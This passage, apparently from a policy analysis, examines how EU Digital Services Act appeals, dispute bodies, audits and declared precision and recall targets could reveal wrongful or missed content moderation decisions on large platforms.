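The ceiling is also most useful when calculated separately for each kind of harm. Suppose 950,000 of the million removals were spam, 50,000 were threats, and all 140,000 confirmed misses were threats. The overall ceiling is still 87.7%, but recall on threats is at most 50,000 / 190,000, or 26%.

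### Why a clean result proves nothing

In the earlier example, a platform wrongly removed 10,000 of 100,000 posts and restored only 720 after appeals. With an error budget of 5%, it passes the check because 0.72% is below 5%, even though its real error rate is 10%, twice the budget.

Sometimes the check can't find a problem even if one exists. For example, if users can appeal against only 2% of a platform's removals, reversals can never exceed a budget of 3% of removals. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as uninformative, separately from cases where the check could have found a problem and didn't.

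Errors can also stay hidden when the people deciding appeals share the model's misunderstandings. If a model misreads a dialect, and those people learned the rules from the same training material, they may reject good appeals. York and McSherry want people to decide every appeal, which should help with context but doesn't remove this problem. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5 to 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review made no appreciable difference to how often a higher court later sent cases back.

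A platform can reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals, which corrects no wrongful removals, so a fall in reversals needs an explanation before anyone treats it as good news. Groups that seldom appeal also get the least protection, so a low number of reversals is no evidence that a platform treats people fairly.

Comparing reversals with the platform's own sample of removals can reveal a problem with the records, but it doesn't show that moderation is getting worse. Suppose the sample implies at most 25,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has reversed 47,000. Either the sample is faulty or the two records cover different decisions. If moderation deteriorates and the sample tracks it correctly, the sampled error rate rises along with the reversals, so the records almost never contradict each other.

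### Why the DSA provides no target

Under the DSA templates, platforms report precision and recall after the reporting period ends and explain how they calculated them. No provision requires them to declare a target beforehand, and Facebook had never promised a recall higher than the 52% it reported.

Accuracy figures are also hard to judge from outside, because a platform may define accuracy as the share of decisions that users did not successfully appeal against, as TikTok in effect did in 2023. Outsiders can't then use appeals to check the figure, because it is calculated from them.

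Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare targets for precision and recall for a defined set of decisions, such as automated removals for threats in Polish over six months. Platforms would fix the targets without looking at complaints and publish them beside the counts of removals, reversals and confirmed misses. The paper also sets out the objections:

- Platforms would declare easy targets. The proposed remedy is to require the figure that the company uses internally and a public reason for any change.
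- Targets for every rule, language and product would be a heavy burden. Ten policies in 24 languages already make 240 targets. Platforms could set them only where there are enough decisions for the check to work.
- A company could change the set of decisions to suit the target, so it should publish the definition at the same time and keep it fixed.
- A compulsory method of measurement might be a bad one. The law can require a target while leaving the method to the platform, which would have to disclose it.

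Easy targets are the most serious problem because outsiders can't see which figure a company uses internally, though an auditor could ask for it. Even a low target would give the public some information, and a company that announced it would accept wrongly removing 15% of posts in Maltese would have to defend that to Maltese users. Exempting small languages to reduce the burden also has a drawback, because moderation is often weakest in those languages.

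### What complaints and disputes in the EU show

In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions after complaints, which is enough to make such checks useful. But the total combines many companies and kinds of decision, so it can't be used to test any one platform's error rate.

Users who lose a complaint, or whose report the platform rejects, can go to an independent dispute body certified under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. These users kept pursuing their cases after losing once, so their cases were probably stronger than most.

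Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, judges whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. Its decisions don't bind the platform. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 (70%) of 1,433 cases about posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up.

| Platform | Reported hate speech cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with leaving the post up |
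|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

These percentages depend on which posts people dispute, so they are not error rates. Three organizations that campaign on hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 disputes the centre reviewed about posts left up, and they were collecting examples of posts that platforms should have removed. The centre agreed with them in 68% of cases, ranging from 84% for digiQ in Slovakia to 64% for the "Never Again" Association in Poland. Suppose a platform handles 100,000 reports of hate speech, and a campaign group disputes 1,000 posts that were left up and that it considers clear cases. The group might win 700 of those disputes whether the platform's error rate was 5% or 30%. TikTok's 83% may therefore reflect which groups monitor TikTok as much as how well it moderates.

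The figures are much stronger as a minimum. By the centre's reading of the platforms' own rules, platforms left up at least 1,006 hateful posts after someone had reported them. Some of these were clear cases. The nonprofit Vigilia Tech sent in hundreds of racist posts from the time of a Champions League football match in March 2026, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. When the centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of these cases and disagreed with Meta in all of them, and several of the posts were still on Instagram.

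Platforms can also affect which cases the centre reviews. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre usually decides in the user's favour by default, without judging the post. It made 7,378 default decisions and reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 59% of them. Counting the default decisions as proven errors would raise that share to 88%. For posts that platforms had removed, the centre overturned 52% of the decisions it could review, but platforms had withheld the content in about two-thirds of such cases. If they tended to supply the content when they expected to win, the true share of wrong removals is higher. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts.

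The result often changes little for users. After more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three organizations, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### What the yearly audits test

The largest platforms and search engines must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the DSA each year. Critics have long called transparency reports public relations because nobody could verify them, and Zornetta (2026) sees the audits as one of the law's most significant answers to that problem. The EU's rules, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, require auditors to be highly but not absolutely confident that they have missed no misstatements. Another provision, quoted by the compliance company Holistic AI, requires them to assess whether published information contains errors or omissions that could make it misleading.

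The accounting firm KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, compared 23 audit reports published in late 2025. Auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of individual obligations, up from 72% a year earlier, and negative opinions on 6%, down from 11%. But 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall, because one failure is usually enough. Google notes that EY found its five services compliant on 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, but that a single negative conclusion makes a service's overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how serious the failures were.

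The results for some obligations that matter most to moderation were weaker than the average.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess serious risks to users and society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Publish reports on moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Publish accuracy by language and figures on moderators | 43% | 33% | 14% | 10% |
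| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Audit findings have some value. Auditors found that some platforms had published no accuracy figures for their automation, and that some published reports didn't match the companies' internal data. The audits also show that people who report threats often never hear back, which is a legitimate complaint.

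But an auditor can reach a positive opinion without finding out how many threats a platform misses. Holznagel explains why in a reading of the first round of audits. EY agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, and used the text of the DSA as its audit criteria, adding any definitions Meta had. In the audit of its app store, Google likewise took responsibility for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports, EY describes inspecting one submission. For YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems.

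EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. These included several provisions on handling reports of illegal content and those on assessing and reducing risks. In effect, the audit gave no conclusions where a regulator already suspected problems. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding conclusions for this reason.

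*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes one auditor that behaved differently. FTI Consulting audited X while the Commission was investigating it, and still gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks. X leaves borderline posts up but limits their reach, and FTI criticized it for treating this policy only as a remedy, without asking whether it also created risks. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors from time to time, so X may have switched for other reasons, but the timing gives other auditors a reason to be careful.

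Platforms don't always escape a critical auditor this way. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to verify the age of all its visitors. But Scott and Jahangir caution that this year's reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Auditors have a fair reason to avoid judging whether a platform has adequately reduced a risk such as hate speech. Nobody has settled what counts as adequate, and the Commission may later contradict a firm that guesses. Declared targets would make the auditors' job easier, because an accounting firm that won't interpret the law can still check that 47,000 reversals exceed a declared limit of 30,000. Such firms already routinely compare known errors with the amount they will tolerate.

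### Rules a regulator could write

Regulators can choose among several rules to make platforms protect users better, but a company can satisfy each of them without protecting users any better.

| Rule | How a platform could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of removals | Remove more spam and copies of known images, as the Indonesian figures suggest | Use the number only to find platforms that do almost nothing |
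| Deadline for reported posts | Remove every reported post unread, or reject reports just as quickly | Recheck a random sample of the fastest decisions |
| Precision alone | Act only on blatant cases, and add easy removals to raise the average | Require separate figures for each harm, and pair them with recall |
| Declared targets for both errors | Set easy targets, narrow the rules, or use labellers who don't recognize veiled threats | Publish reasons for changes, and have outsiders label a sample |
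| Severity-weighted recall | Classify difficult harms as mild, or remove too much of anything severe | Fix the weights in advance, and set a minimum precision |

Severity-weighted recall, the measure used in the invented example with two thresholds, is the share of harm that the platform stops. The example can show which choices each rule would permit, though the limits in the rules are also invented. The last column adds human reviewers for uncertain posts, who are wrong one time in ten.

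| Rule | High threshold | Lower threshold | High threshold plus reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40,000 removals a day | Fails (37,495) | Passes (53,950) | Passes (about 45,100) |
| Precision of at least 95% | Passes (97.3%) | Fails (81.6%) | Passes (95.8%) |
| Precision of at least 95% and recall of at least 70% | Passes (73% recall) | Fails on precision | Passes (86.5% recall) |
| Precision of at least 95% and severity-weighted recall of at least 50% | Fails (11.3% of harm) | Fails on precision | Passes (57.5% of harm) |

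A deadline can't distinguish between the three options because it covers only reported posts. The high threshold meets targets for both errors even though it leaves up 95% of the veiled threats. Only the rule that limits wrongful removals and gives more weight to severe harm forces the platform to pay for reviewers. Separate recall targets for threats and for nude photographs would have a similar effect, without requiring the regulator to decide exactly how much worse a threat is.

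York and McSherry would object to parts of this. They oppose laws that in effect require automated moderation, as a recall target over everything people post would on any large platform. They also don't want policymakers to dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular kinds of expression. A government that sets severity weights could give a high weight to criticism of its ministers. This risk is smaller if platforms choose and publish their own weights and outsiders test the results with their own posts, but then a company can choose weights that suit its existing system. A regulator could reasonably begin with declared targets for a few harms that nearly everyone agrees are severe, such as threats of violence and child sexual abuse, and rely on disclosure for the rest until it has seen how platforms respond.
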